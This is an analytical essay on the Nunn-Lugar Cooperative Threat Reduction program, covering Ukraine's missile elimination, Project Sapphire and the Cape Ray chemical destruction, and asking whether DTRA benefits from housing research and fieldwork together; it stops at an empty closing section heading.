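Force also has limits as a way to secure dangerous material. In June 2026 the United States was close to a deal to end a war with Iran, and a US official was 80% to 85% sure that the two sides would sign a memorandum that month. They still had to work out the removal of Iran's nuclear material (Shutt, 2026, *Removal of Iranian nuclear materials to be worked out*). American officials were therefore still negotiating over the material after a bombing campaign and a war, although a CTR team could have removed it if Iran had agreed.

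## How is a weapon system dismantled, from first request to final audit?

A CTR project starts when a government asks for help with a weapon and ends when someone takes responsibility for whatever is left. Harahan (2014), in *With Courage and Persistence*, DTRA's official history of the program, follows many projects from start to finish. The ones in Ukraine, which became a model for other countries, went through roughly these steps:

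| Step | Who decides | What can stop it | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The partner government | The partner wants to keep the weapon, or US law does not allow the work | An official request, often based on a national plan |
| Site survey | Technical teams from both countries | Secrecy rules or refused access | An agreed description of the work |
| Implementing agreement | Defense officials on both sides | Disputes over scope or duties | A signed text with a spending limit |
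| Cost estimate | Pentagon program managers | Lack of money or objections in Congress | A budget for the project and notice to Congress |
| Choice of contractor | The US contracting officer, with advice from the partner | Too few qualified bidders | A contract with a schedule |
| Delivery | The contractor and the partner's customs service | Delays at the port | A joint inventory and a letter transferring custody |
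| Destruction | The partner's military and the contractor | Missing permits, accidents or a change of policy | Treaty inspection, satellite images or an American officer's certificate |
| Audit | American officials | Secrecy at the site | Records and a look at the equipment or the work |
| Handover | Both governments | Disagreement over who pays for upkeep | A joint list of what each side keeps |

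One Pentagon office chose the projects, negotiated the agreements and notified Congress. Another, with program managers at the Defense Nuclear Agency, worked out the details and hired the contractors. The two sides sometimes quarreled. One accused the other of making commitments in the field, and the other complained that it lacked the authority to keep projects on schedule. This division of labor survived the 1998 merger that created DTRA.

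The early cost estimates were rough. In December 1993 the United States promised Kazakhstan up to $70 million to destroy missile silos, a figure officials had worked out in Washington. Kazakhstan then had 60 days to describe what it needed, and the Pentagon had another 60 to respond.

Partner governments received equipment and services instead of cash. American officials had to buy these in open competition, so they needed an exact description of every item. John Connell, who ran the missile projects at the Defense Nuclear Agency, remembered his first meeting with a Ukrainian delegation. The American buyers asked how many drill bits the Ukrainians wanted and whether the sizes were metric, and the Ukrainians had no idea. At other meetings the Ukrainians brought only a picture of a bulldozer or a crane from a catalogue.

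### Ukraine's intercontinental missiles

Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles in silos, all held by the 43rd Rocket Army. 130 were SS-19s, which used liquid fuel and carried six nuclear warheads each. The other 46 were SS-24s, a newer solid-fuel missile that carried ten warheads. Ukraine had to eliminate them all by December 2001 under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces.

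In October 1993 Ukraine signed an umbrella agreement, with $175 million of American aid. In November its cabinet approved a plan to dismantle the SS-19s first. The government postponed a decision on the SS-24s until it could see whether Russia and the United States would keep their promises. After two weeks of talks, Ukraine and the United States signed an implementing agreement on missile elimination on 5 December. William Perry, by then secretary of defense, visited a missile base in March 1994 and raised the funding for that agreement from $135 million to $185 million.

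Removing the warheads was the most urgent step, and American contractors had no role in it. In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a deal under which Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply free fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, which produced 40% to 50% of the country's electricity. Ukrainian rocket troops removed the warheads from the missiles, and Russian officers took them away by train. The United States had given Russia armored blankets and special railcar containers for this kind of transport.

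The rocket army shipped 675 warheads in 1994, 477 in 1995 and 174 in 1996. The last train left on 31 May 1996. Weapons from Ukraine's bombers brought the total to about 1,800. Russia could count the arriving warheads, and Ukraine could count the trains bringing fuel in the other direction.

Taking an SS-19 out of service took eight days. Technicians removed the warhead on the first day, while the missile was still in its silo. They spent three days draining the propellants and two removing sensitive equipment. On the seventh day a crane lifted the missile out, and on the eighth they drained the remaining propellant and drove the missile to the main base.

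The rocket army did much of this with its own equipment, because the American equipment was late. By autumn 1994 the Pentagon had committed more than $100 million to Ukraine but spent only about $4 million there that year. Valery Shmarov, Ukraine's new defense minister, complained publicly that the aid "practically has not started". Some equipment arrived but was stuck in port for weeks or months because no American was there to sign for it, or because customs officers did not accept that it was exempt from duty.

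The United States hired Hughes Technical Services to receive, deliver and repair the equipment. At a military depot in Uman, American and Ukrainian officials inspected each delivery together, listed anything missing and signed a letter transferring custody to the Ukrainian defense ministry. About 300 heavy items, including cranes, excavators and road graders, went through this process, most in 1995 and 1996.

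In November 1994, Perry also suggested to Shmarov that the United States hire one large American company to manage the whole elimination job, instead of sending machines and leaving Ukraine to organize the work. The two governments agreed on the principles in December and planned a joint visit to a silo and command posts in January to work out what the job involved. They signed a new implementing agreement in June 1995, and Bechtel, an American engineering company, won the $25 million contract in September. Getting from the proposal to a contract took ten months, even with a defense secretary pushing for speed.

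Ukraine insisted that local firms do most of the work. Russia still used the SS-19, so the Ukrainian parliament would not let Americans near the missile's secret parts. General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, who commanded the rocket army, wanted the subcontractors to hire his former officers because the work was dangerous and they knew the silos. Bechtel's manager replied that American law required competition, but he invited the general to name several qualified firms that could bid. Many of the winning firms hired former rocket officers. By 1997 Bechtel's manager estimated that 98% of the people on the job were Ukrainian.

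On 5 January 1996 the American, Russian and Ukrainian defense ministers turned a key and blew up the first SS-19 silo. At a typical site, workers cut up the steel blast door for scrap, blew up the equipment rooms and launch tube, and tore down the surrounding buildings. The contract required them to destroy each silo to a depth of six meters. As START I required, they then left the hole open for 90 days so that American satellites could confirm the destruction. Afterward they filled it with rubble and soil. A crew usually spent 40 to 44 days at one site.

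The work nearly stalled that spring because the Ukrainian office in charge had not arranged environmental surveys or local permits. Defense ministry rules also required 45 days of missile training for anyone working at a site. In May, Ukraine's president put Mikhtyuk in charge of all the eliminations, which the Americans had not expected. The new defense minister then got the access rules changed and obtained a tax exemption for the contractors. Ukrainian crews destroyed 60 silos in 1996, 50 in 1997 and the last 20 in 1998, as scheduled.

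Restoring the land took longer. American officials had agreed to a basic technical cleanup, while Ukrainian ministries wanted soil fit for farming, which cost much more. The general restoration program did not start until autumn 1997. Contractors restored 25 silo sites that year, 84 in 1998 and 20 in 1999, for a total of 129 out of 130. The remaining site is presumably the first silo, where the three defense ministers had planted sunflowers for photographers in June 1996.

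Ukraine had no plant for destroying SS-19 missiles, because the Soviet Union had put all such plants in Russia. In September 1994 the American company Morrison-Knudsen won a $27 million contract to convert a missile factory in Dnipropetrovsk. The converted plant opened in July 1996. Workers cleaned toxic residue from each missile with hot water, steam and nitrogen, then drilled holes in the motors. American treaty inspectors checked the missile before the workers cut it up and recovered the precious metals.

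The ban on cash applied to the Ukrainian government but not to workers' wages. Morrison-Knudsen could not open a local bank account, so every two weeks its managers collected $25,000 to $30,000 in hundred-dollar bills from a bank and counted out the pay.

The plant destroyed 111 missiles, the last in February 1999. Ukraine sent the other 19 to Russia to pay oil and gas debts. Ukraine had consented to that project, but it still sold Russia some spare SS-19s that had never been in service. The United States had already hired a contractor to help destroy 31 of the spares when Russia's president announced in 2003 that his country had bought 30. American officials had not been told.

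The missiles also left more than 3,800 metric tons of heptyl, a toxic fuel. The United States paid for storage tanks and rail containers, and Bechtel had moved all the fuel to depots by July 1998. American officials offered to pay for burning it in Ukraine or taking it to Russia for processing, but Ukraine decided to sell it to Russia. Harahan's figure of 100,000 tons for the oxidizer, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, is probably about ten times too high. In 1995 crews drained about 2.4 tons of oxidizer for each ton of fuel, which would make the total a little over 9,000 tons.

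**Housing.** Ukrainian law entitled retiring officers to a home, so the government could not close the missile bases until it had housed them. It expected to be about 2,500 homes short. In 1994 the United States awarded a $10 million contract for 300 prefabricated houses and a $16 million contract for 195 apartments. By January 1996 the builders had finished 203 houses and 135 apartments, a small part of the shortage. Money from selling the missile scrap paid for more apartments.

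In Ukraine, the project needed housing for officers as much as it needed cranes or explosives. The housing also helped to earn the cooperation of these officers, whose careers the project was ending. Some members of Congress disliked paying for foreign officers' homes, and the current CTR law forbids it.

In May 1997 Ukraine finally agreed to give up its newer missiles, the SS-24s. Each missile weighed more than 105 tons with its canister, so contractors repaired 450 kilometers of roads and 71 bridges. Crews removed all 46 missiles from their silos between 1998 and 2001.

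The audit was harder because Alexander Romanov, who ran the factory that took the missiles apart in Pavlograd, refused to let Americans watch. Russia still had SS-24s, and Ukraine had agreed to keep the technology secret. The umbrella agreement gave the United States a right to examine the work it paid for, but this did not get the Americans into the factory. After long negotiations, the two sides asked a Ukrainian missile design bureau to study the process and choose points where the factory could stop the line and cover the secret parts. The American contractor's staff could then come in and check that the work had been done.

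The solid fuel was never fully disposed of. Ukraine wanted to wash it out with high-pressure water and turn it into mining explosives, but American experts doubted that this was safe. They agreed to a pilot plant, which fell far behind schedule. In 2003 the Pentagon stopped paying, partly because the full project would cost about $100 million, compared with about $6 million for burning the fuel in the open. Ukraine objected that it had agreed to take the missiles apart because the United States had promised to build the plant. The 163 sections of rocket motor stayed in warehouses in Pavlograd, and by 2004 running those warehouses was the only CTR project still active for eliminating Ukraine's strategic weapons.

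A joint team listed all the American equipment and recommended sending 317 items to CTR projects in Russia. Other vehicles and office equipment went to a border security program in Ukraine, and the defense ministry kept some of the rest, along with 363 metric tons of fuel.

Ukraine disbanded the 43rd Rocket Army in August 2002. By Harahan's count, the United States had contributed $471 million and Russia had provided $5 billion in reactor fuel and gas credits. The American money paid for most of the destruction, but the Russian fuel and credits probably did more to persuade Ukraine to give up the warheads.

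### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan's weapons-grade uranium, enough for 20 to 25 nuclear weapons, required a much faster operation. The National Security Archive (2014), a research group that published declassified records of the operation, reports that the Soviet Union left the uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the northeast of the country, after abandoning a submarine project. In 1993 Kazakhstan's government concluded that it had to either guard the uranium to international standards or get rid of it, and asked the American ambassador, William Courtney, for advice.

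DTRA did not yet exist, and several agencies shared the work:

- The State Department handled the diplomacy through Courtney and his embassy. The plant's director had also secretly approached Andrew Weber, an embassy officer, about selling the uranium. In an interview published as Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*, Weber described going to a site and asking the people there as a form of intelligence in its own right. Nunn-Lugar gave Americans a reason to make such visits.
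- The Department of Energy provided the nuclear expertise. In early 1994 Elwood Gift, one of its engineers, went to the plant with Weber and took samples. He found about 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 90%. The plant had a simple fence, basic padlocks and no proper alarms. Weber also reported packing crates marked for shipment to Iran.
- The Department of Defense coordinated the operation. Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, led a team from several agencies that recommended flying the uranium to the United States. The Air Force supplied the aircraft.
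- Kazakhstan's Atomic Energy Agency led the local team and negotiated with the Americans.

President Clinton accepted the plan in March 1994, but legal and diplomatic problems delayed the work until autumn. American law required the government to publish an environmental assessment, and Starr feared that the people preparing it might leak the plan and that thieves or a hostile government could get to the uranium first, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. The Russian government had first denied knowing about the uranium, but its prime minister accepted the removal when Vice President Gore told him about it in June. In August an advance team went to plan the transport.

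Three C-5 cargo planes carried people and equipment to Kazakhstan between 8 and 10 October. Repackaging began on 14 October, according to the declassified *After Action Report*. The material weighed roughly 2,200 kilograms because much of the uranium was mixed with beryllium or other substances. It included metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods and contaminated graphite. A 31-person American team led by Alex Riedy, an Energy Department scientist, worked with the Kazakh team for six weeks to move the material from about 1,000 old containers into 1,299 steel cans, which they packed in drums.

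On 21 November the United States moved 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Ulba, bound for the Energy Department's Y-12 plant in Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. The planes that collected it had arrived with food and medical supplies. *International Safeguarding Sapphire Materials* (1996) explains that the American government then offered to put the uranium under international safeguards, so that inspectors could confirm it would not go back into weapons.

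Kazakhstan received between $15 million and $20 million in cash and goods, including medical equipment, vehicles and computers. The money came partly from CTR and partly from selling the uranium as reactor fuel.

Sapphire was not in the CTR agreements the two countries signed in December 1993, but American officials could use the program's money and contacts when they needed them. They did not have to build a destruction plant, and government staff filled the role that Bechtel and its subcontractors had in Ukraine. Separate departments cooperated to combine technical expertise with fieldwork.

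The Ulba plant now houses an international reserve of low-enriched reactor fuel, which opened in 2017. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium there as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States.

### What the program does now

DTRA divides CTR into five lines of work. The partner counts are for fiscal 2025 and cannot be added up, because a country can take part in more than one line of work.

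| Line of work | Partner countries | Purpose | Example from fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 25 | Make laboratories safer and detect dangerous outbreaks | Renovating a high-containment animal disease laboratory in Thailand |
| Border detection | 16 | Find and stop smuggled WMD materials at land borders, ports and sea | Training 32 Moldovan border police officers to detect radiation |
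| Chemical | 9 | Destroy declared weapons and secure chemicals that could be used to make them | Training 20 Moroccan forensic staff to identify and analyze toxins |
| Nuclear | 6 | Dismantle weapons programs, and secure or move dangerous material | Finishing a garage for heavy equipment at Kazakhstan's former nuclear test site |
| Delivery systems | Not stated | Eliminate missiles and other means of delivering WMD, including seized parts and materials | Disposing of one million pounds of missile-fuel precursor |

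Most of these examples involve training, buildings or equipment, and the program now destroys far fewer weapons than it did in Ukraine. The audits continue on a smaller scale. In fiscal 2025 DTRA checked projects in Cameroon and Vietnam to see whether its partners could account for the aid and were using it properly.

The disposal of the missile-fuel precursor most resembles the older work. The chemical was sodium perchlorate, which manufacturers can turn into ammonium perchlorate, the oxidizer in many solid rocket fuels. A partner country had seized about 450 metric tons of it. DTRA says disposing of it prevented an adversary from building and using several ballistic missiles, but does not name either country or explain how it got rid of the chemical. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence than they did in Ukraine, where the silos stayed open for satellites to photograph.

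The seizure also meant that DTRA could work with the country that had seized the chemical, without needing consent from the adversary that wanted it for missiles.

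## Does having research and fieldwork in one agency improve the results?

Keeping research and fieldwork in one agency has two expected benefits. People who handle real weapons learn what equipment they lack and can tell researchers. Researchers can then develop tools that field teams could not buy because almost no one else needs them, such as equipment for destroying nerve agent ingredients on a ship. A fair test compares DTRA with two separate agencies that have a good working contract, since two agencies that ignored each other would obviously do worse.

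The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) that DTRA had no laboratories of its own and relied on those of the military services, the Department of Energy and universities. DTRA still works largely through others, and counts 625 research partners in universities, industry and government since fiscal 2021. The 1998 merger therefore put field teams in the same agency as the people who choose and pay for research, but mostly not with the researchers themselves.

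### Destroying Syria's chemical weapons at sea

In 2014 an American crew destroyed about 600 metric tons of Syrian chemicals aboard the *Cape Ray*, a government cargo ship. The machine they used, the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System, came from the Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, an Army laboratory in Maryland.

Most of the cargo was methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF, which turns into the nerve agent sarin when mixed with the right alcohol. Hydrolysis means breaking a chemical apart with water. Each DF molecule has two fluorine atoms, and water replaces the first almost instantly and the second soon afterward:

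CH₃P(O)F₂ + 2 H₂O → CH₃P(O)(OH)₂ + 2 HF

The products are methylphosphonic acid, which cannot be used as a weapon, and hydrogen fluoride, which is very corrosive, so the process also needs an alkali to neutralize the acid. The rest of the cargo was sulfur mustard, a blister agent that reacts properly only with hot water, so the system had heaters that could bring water to 90°C.

A titanium reactor holding 2,200 gallons (about 8,300 liters) mixed the chemicals for three hours at a time. This destroyed 99.9% of them, which the U.S. Army's *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System* (2014) gives as the standard under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the process produced five to 14 times the original volume of chemicals in waste, according to the Edgewood Chemical Biological Center (2013). Commercial plants on land had to dispose of that waste.

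The hydrolysis project began before anyone knew it would be needed. On 27 December 2012 the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the Pentagon, asked what technology could destroy bulk liquid agents in a remote and possibly dangerous place, and be ready within six to 12 months. Andrew Weber, who had helped find Kazakhstan's uranium as an embassy officer, was by then an assistant secretary of defense, and he approved the project on 28 January. DTRA's first $1.6 million arrived a week later and the rest of the money in March. More than 50 Edgewood employees worked 13,000 hours on the project and demonstrated a working system on 27 June 2013.

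Eight weeks later, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people, and perhaps more than 1,000, in Ghouta, near Damascus. On 14 September Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The American planners had imagined using six systems at two or three sites inside Syria, but that was too dangerous, and no other country volunteered to have the chemicals destroyed on its soil. Edgewood, DTRA and the Pentagon's acquisition office for chemical and biological defense proposed destroying them on a ship.

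In *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System Design and Deployment*, Tim Blades, Edgewood's director of operations, lists problems that no laboratory test on land would have revealed. The ship's propeller shook the equipment, and the liquids sloshed when the ship rolled. Crews had to move DF tanks weighing more than 8,000 pounds along aisles about eight feet wide. Engineers added bracing, fitted carbon filters to the ventilation and set limits on how far the ship could roll before work stopped. Once the work began, solids built up in the tanks where the crew neutralized the acid.

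The crew started on 7 July 2014, 17 months after DTRA's first payment, and finished on 17 August. In those 42 days they destroyed 580 tons of DF and 20 tons of mustard, about 14 tons a day. *Aberdeen Units Earn Award for Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2014), a news report from that December, has nearly identical figures. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, watched the work and certified it.

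| Stage | Who paid | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | DTRA, as manager of chemical and biological research money | Edgewood, with Army specialists in destroying chemical weapons |
| Second and third prototypes | The Pentagon's acquisition office | The same team |
| Installation on the ship | DTRA's CTR program | Edgewood and the ship's operating company |
| Destruction at sea | DTRA's CTR program | Edgewood ran the chemistry, a CTR contractor supported it, and the Navy commanded the mission |

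Blades credits DTRA with paying for all the operations on the ship but does not put a total cost on the mission.

DTRA's money was essential, but Edgewood did most of the inventing. When the government patented the system, the patent went to seven Edgewood employees, the U.S. Army (2017) reported. They chose hydrolysis because nothing else could be ready in time, and based the design on an Army plant in Maryland that had destroyed 1,621 tons of mustard between 2003 and 2005. They also reused two of the plant's surplus reactor vessels. Much of the same organization then operated the machine at sea. This is good evidence that research and fieldwork belong together, but Edgewood combined them, under a contract with DTRA.

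The request also came from an advisory panel and a senior Pentagon official rather than from a CTR team that had run into the problem abroad. DTRA's own contribution was funding. It could pay for a prototype with no certain use, and a year later its CTR program could pay to run it. Having one director over both accounts probably helped, but the project still crossed an agency boundary, because DTRA had handed the technology to the acquisition office in between.

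### Ebola tests and treatments

The Pentagon had worked on Ebola for more than a decade before the 2014 epidemic in West Africa because an enemy could use the virus as a weapon. Drug companies had much less reason to, since earlier outbreaks had been small. The 2014 epidemic caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths.

The diagnostic tests were the clearest success. In *A test of medical readiness*, Christopher (2017) reports that one of them confirmed the first Ebola cases in Sierra Leone, and that Defense Department staff in seven mobile laboratories processed 4,709 samples in 2014 and 2015. Christopher was chief medical officer of the office that supplied the test kits. That office was part of the Pentagon's acquisition organization and separate from DTRA.

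The Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, another body outside DTRA, did the research behind the authorized test. According to Air Force Medicine, the institute's scientists had worked in the region since 2006, developing tests for Lassa fever. An institute official said in the U.S. Army's *USAMRIID Supports Ebola Virus Outbreak in West Africa* that this work let the institute try out its tests "in a real-world setting where these diseases naturally occur."

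The official's description matched the first expected benefit almost exactly, but it was about an Army laboratory. The military had been getting this benefit for decades. The National Academies describe a Navy laboratory in Egypt, founded in 1942, whose staff stayed through the 1967 war and a seven-year break in diplomatic relations. Scientists there and at a sister laboratory in Taiwan helped develop oral rehydration therapy, a simple treatment for cholera.

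DTRA's best-known early investment was ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies that it began funding in February 2013. In animal tests, ZMapp saved every monkey, even when treatment began three days after infection. According to *NVAC Brief* (Hone, 2014), a DTRA presentation given during the epidemic, DTRA would next pay for more animal studies, one health agency would make the drug, and another would run the first human trial.

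Doctors gave ZMapp and two other experimental drugs backed by the Pentagon, favipiravir and TKM-Ebola, to Ebola patients evacuated to the United States and Europe. Trials of favipiravir and TKM-Ebola did not confirm the promising animal results. ZMapp's results looked better, but its trial started too late to enroll many patients. In a larger trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, two newer antibody treatments did better than ZMapp. The early funding gave doctors drugs to try, but not a proven cure.

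The vaccine worked much better. In a trial in West Africa, nobody who had received it at least ten days earlier caught the disease. Sources disagree about DTRA's part in its development. *Ring of Hope*, an article distributed by the military's media service, DVIDS, states that DTRA paid for the original development. Hone's presentation instead credits work at the University of Texas, funded by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, followed by work at Canada's public health agency. Hone's version seems more reliable, because Hone worked for DTRA and was writing before the vaccine had succeeded. According to another DVIDS article, DTRA became involved in 2014, when it paid for three batches of vaccine, animal studies and the first human trial. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research started that trial in October, according to Defense Media Network's *How the 2014 West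 African Ebola response showcased the U.S. military's infectious disease expertise*.

DTRA also worked on the outbreak itself. Its biological threat reduction program hired a contractor to build, equip and deploy mobile laboratories in West Africa. Both sides of the agency were therefore working on the same epidemic, as supporters of the merger would hope. But the drugs and the vaccine passed between two federal departments, several companies and a foreign government, and those handovers depended on agreements rather than a common director.

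### Fifteen years on one target

The work behind the June 2025 strikes on Iran depended more on DTRA. In remarks published as DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), Caine said that in 2009 a DTRA officer saw intelligence photographs of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. It was Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant. A colleague soon joined him, and the two studied the site for more than 15 years, tracking the digging, the rock, the building materials, the ventilation shafts and the equipment going in and out.

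They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could reliably destroy the plant. According to Caine, they then worked with industry and military tacticians on the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb that buries itself before exploding. The program carried out hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-size bombs on realistic targets. It also ran so many simulations that, for a time, it was the country's largest user of supercomputer hours.

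The plan of attack required detailed knowledge of both the weapon, which came from the research, and the tunnels, which came from the target study. Planners aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. The first would break the concrete cap that the Iranians had just added, the next four would fall down the open shaft and explode inside, and the sixth was a spare. Each bomb had its own fuse setting and angle of impact.

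Having research and fieldwork in one agency probably made a real difference here. The officers did not know in 2009 what they would eventually need, so nobody could have written it into a contract. The work was also too secret for them to discuss with their families. Two organizations could have shared the work, but only by keeping the same people, clearances and priorities for 15 years.

However, Caine was praising his own side after a military operation. He made the bomb sound like a product of the Fordow study, but DTRA was already testing an early version in 2007. The study more likely shaped the later tests and how the Air Force used the bomb. *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success* (Vergun, 2025) describes DTRA's role more modestly, saying that it contributed to the bomb's development, modeled its effects and helped test it before passing it to the Air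 Force.

Caine reported that the bombs hit their aim points and exploded as designed. This is evidence that the research worked, but it does not show how far the attack set back Iran's nuclear program. In July 2025 the intelligence agencies were still assessing the damage. The DTRA officers studied Fordow from a distance and did not inspect the site or dismantle anything there, so the case supports combining weapons research with the study of targets more than combining research with Nunn-Lugar fieldwork.

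### Technical reachback

Most contact between DTRA's specialists and people in the field is far more routine. A military headquarters might ask the reachback unit where a toxic cloud will drift, or what would happen if a bomb hit a chemical store. The unit's analysts run computer models or find the right expert, then send back an answer. Civilians can benefit too. GAO describes an earlier case in which DTRA's operations center used its chemical attack software to predict how a spill from a derailed train would spread.

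The unit belongs to the research directorate, so when the models handle a question badly, analysts can take it to the people who fund improvements to the models. The unit receives about three requests a day, but that figure doesn't show how often an answer changed a decision or led to new research.

DTRA says that one of its permanent offices answers questions from military commands, the armed services, the Joint Staff, the defense secretary's office, intelligence agencies and other federal agencies. Nearly all of these customers work outside DTRA and do not share a director with its researchers. They get answers because the office has the staff, the models and the duty to respond. A separate dismantlement agency could use the same service, provided its questions did not always wait behind those of military commanders.

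### Evidence against the merger

Much of Nunn-Lugar's most impressive work, including Project Sapphire and the removal of Ukraine's nuclear warheads, happened before the 1998 merger that created DTRA, so it did not require the merger. Research and fieldwork were not completely separate in those years, though, because the Defense Nuclear Agency was already managing CTR contracts alongside its weapons research.

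GAO's 2004 review identified two critical problems with the program: Russia did not always pay its agreed share, and its ministries often kept Americans out of nuclear and biological sites. So a shortage of technology was not the main difficulty in this later period either, and a better detector is of little use to a team that cannot enter the site.

GAO also found that DTRA officials put combat support first among the agency's functions. The research program still reflects that priority. Its branch for countering WMD has units for defeating buried targets, weapons devices and an adversary's pathways to acquiring weapons. Its nuclear branch studies weapons effects, detection and how well American systems would survive a nuclear attack. No unit in the research directorate is named for dismantling weapons or for CTR. In its 2026 research budget, DTRA said its work focused mainly on China's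 WMD threats and listed the American nuclear deterrent first among its core functions.

Some of this research still helps field teams, especially work on detection and protective suits. DTRA's own list of research used in operations has 11 entries from 2015 to 2025. The closest to threat reduction is a set of modeling tools, delivered in 2017 and meant to end the need for 20 African countries to keep live samples of the virus that causes rinderpest, a cattle disease. The list also includes a map-based system for coordinating hurricane relief, an isolation unit for transporting COVID-19 patients, and software that estimates how well military units could fight after a nuclear explosion. It contains no project to destroy another country's weapons with that country's consent, though it starts a year too late to include the *Cape Ray*.

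Putting related jobs under one director did not by itself make them useful to each other. The merger also made DTRA responsible for reviewing export licenses, but it lost that job in August 2001, less than three years after its founding, because senior officials thought the reviews did not combine well with its other work.

### The National Nuclear Security Administration

DTRA can be compared with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile and runs nonproliferation programs around the world. Unlike DTRA, NNSA has national laboratories with their own scientists and facilities. Its nonproliferation office pays the laboratories to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions, finding hidden weapons work and checking compliance with treaties.

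GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017) is an attempt to find out what happened to this research. NNSA had committed more than $1.1 billion to 511 projects over four years. The auditors examined 91 of them:

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Advanced a technology or the science behind it | 88 |
| Also passed a technology to users | 33 |
| Also led to a technology in active use | 17 |

About one in five projects in the sample reached the field, but the sample does not represent all 511, and some projects were never meant to produce something quickly. One team, for example, developed a method for inspecting warheads in case a future treaty allows it. Another built a hand-held neutron generator for which NNSA had not yet found an interested user. The generator seems a clearer example of research getting too far from the people it was supposed to help.

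GAO's *Nonproliferation R&D* (2002) found that two of NNSA's three research areas had no process for identifying what users needed, although users were generally satisfied with the technologies they received. A 2017 audit found that NNSA's larger research program did not consistently track whether anyone used its results. A much smaller program, which worked on technologies closer to being ready, did track this and judged its success partly by whether users put the technologies into service.

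NNSA's satellite sensors for detecting nuclear explosions are much better connected to their user. Its laboratories have developed and built successive generations of them since the 1960s for a system that the Air Force operates. The Defense Department provides precise requirements and delivery dates. NNSA spent $313 million of its own budget on the sensors and related work between 2012 and 2015. This partnership between two departments has lasted for decades. A tool for monitoring uranium enrichment also reached inspectors from another organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency, who used it in Iran.

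These figures cannot show whether NNSA or DTRA gets more from its research. DTRA reports that it has passed 165 technologies to customers since fiscal 2022, but not how many projects failed to produce one or how many of the technologies are still in use. NNSA also manages research and overseas programs in the same office, so it isn't a clear example of keeping them apart. Its experience does show that researchers may not know what users want even when laboratories, research money and field programs are in one agency.

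### What outside reviewers found

In 2004 GAO tried to judge whether DTRA was meeting its goals and found that the agency's performance report made this difficult. The report listed what DTRA had done in 2002, such as how many military sites it had checked for vulnerabilities, but not how much it had planned to do. DTRA's managers did track progress every quarter, and a 2001 review by the Joint Chiefs of Staff had praised its support for military commanders. DTRA agreed to improve the report and now has formal performance measures. Its strategic objectives for 2022 to 2027 still include reinforcing "the culture and practice of integration" across internal and external boundaries, so its leaders evidently thought this work was unfinished more than 20 years after the agency was formed.

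GAO also found friction between DTRA and the Energy Department, which were both helping to secure Russian nuclear warheads. They had to settle which of them would handle sites that appeared in both plans, what equipment to install and how to train the guards. A single agency might have avoided this, but merging fieldwork with research would not have solved it, because the friction was between two sets of field teams.

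The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) found that coordination among the wider group of agencies that detect nuclear programs and check treaties was "somewhat effective" but fragile, because it depended on personal relationships. Leaders of the research programs at DTRA and NNSA told the report's committee that everyone understood the needs and priorities very well. The State Department's arms control bureau disagreed. It published a list of verification needs every year, but said the list had done little to influence other agencies' research, because nobody kept pressing for it and each program had its own priorities.

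The bureau's complaint deserves more weight than the assurances, because the bureau was the one waiting for the tools. The complaint also shows how a loose arrangement between agencies can fail, since one agency can list its needs without any other being obliged to meet them.

The committee was more encouraged by shared test sites. NNSA and its partners, including DTRA, have set up places where researchers can try equipment on realistic nuclear processes, such as plutonium processing in Idaho and reactor fuel reprocessing in Tennessee. Other agencies can use NNSA's sites for free, and NNSA has used one to train inspectors. Researchers and users from different agencies can see the same equipment succeed or fail there.

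DTRA has had trouble collecting and filing reports from its grantees, a more basic part of sharing research. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Management of Grants* (2026) examined 62 grants for research, training and other support, worth $232.8 million. For 54 of them, DTRA's files had late or missing reports, or no proof of when the reports had arrived. Some grantees could show that they had sent their reports on time, so part of the problem was poor filing.

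The auditors' more serious finding was that DTRA had not sent the Pentagon's central research library a final technical report for any of the 11 grants that had ended, which were worth $36.1 million. DTRA officials did not know they had to. DTRA's own project managers may have read the reports, but researchers and field specialists elsewhere in the department could not find them in the library. DTRA accepted all the recommendations and began making changes.

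### One agency or a standing contract

A standing contract is enough when the people in the field can describe what they need. Edgewood received clear requirements for the hydrolysis system, including how many tons it had to destroy each day and how quickly a crew had to set it up. NNSA gets similarly precise instructions for its satellite sensors. Reachback can also work under a contract, because the customer asks a question and the specialists answer it. The contract would need to guarantee staff time and response times, or dismantlement teams could end up in the same position as the State Department's arms control bureau.

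The case for a single agency is stronger when the need is still unclear, the work is secret and the same people must follow a problem for many years, as with Fordow. A single agency also lets one director pay for a prototype before it has a customer and then pay to use it, as DTRA did for the *Cape Ray*. Two agencies could arrange this too, but both would have to accept the risk, and each could wait for the other to pay first.

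A single agency mainly adds the power to set priorities when nobody can yet write a good contract. This can help or hurt Nunn-Lugar fieldwork. A director can tell researchers to solve a dismantlement problem, but can also tell them to work on bunkers in Iran or nuclear deterrence against China, and DTRA's research has leaned heavily toward that kind of work in recent years.

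## What did Nunn-Lugar achieve, what did it waste and why did Russia leave?

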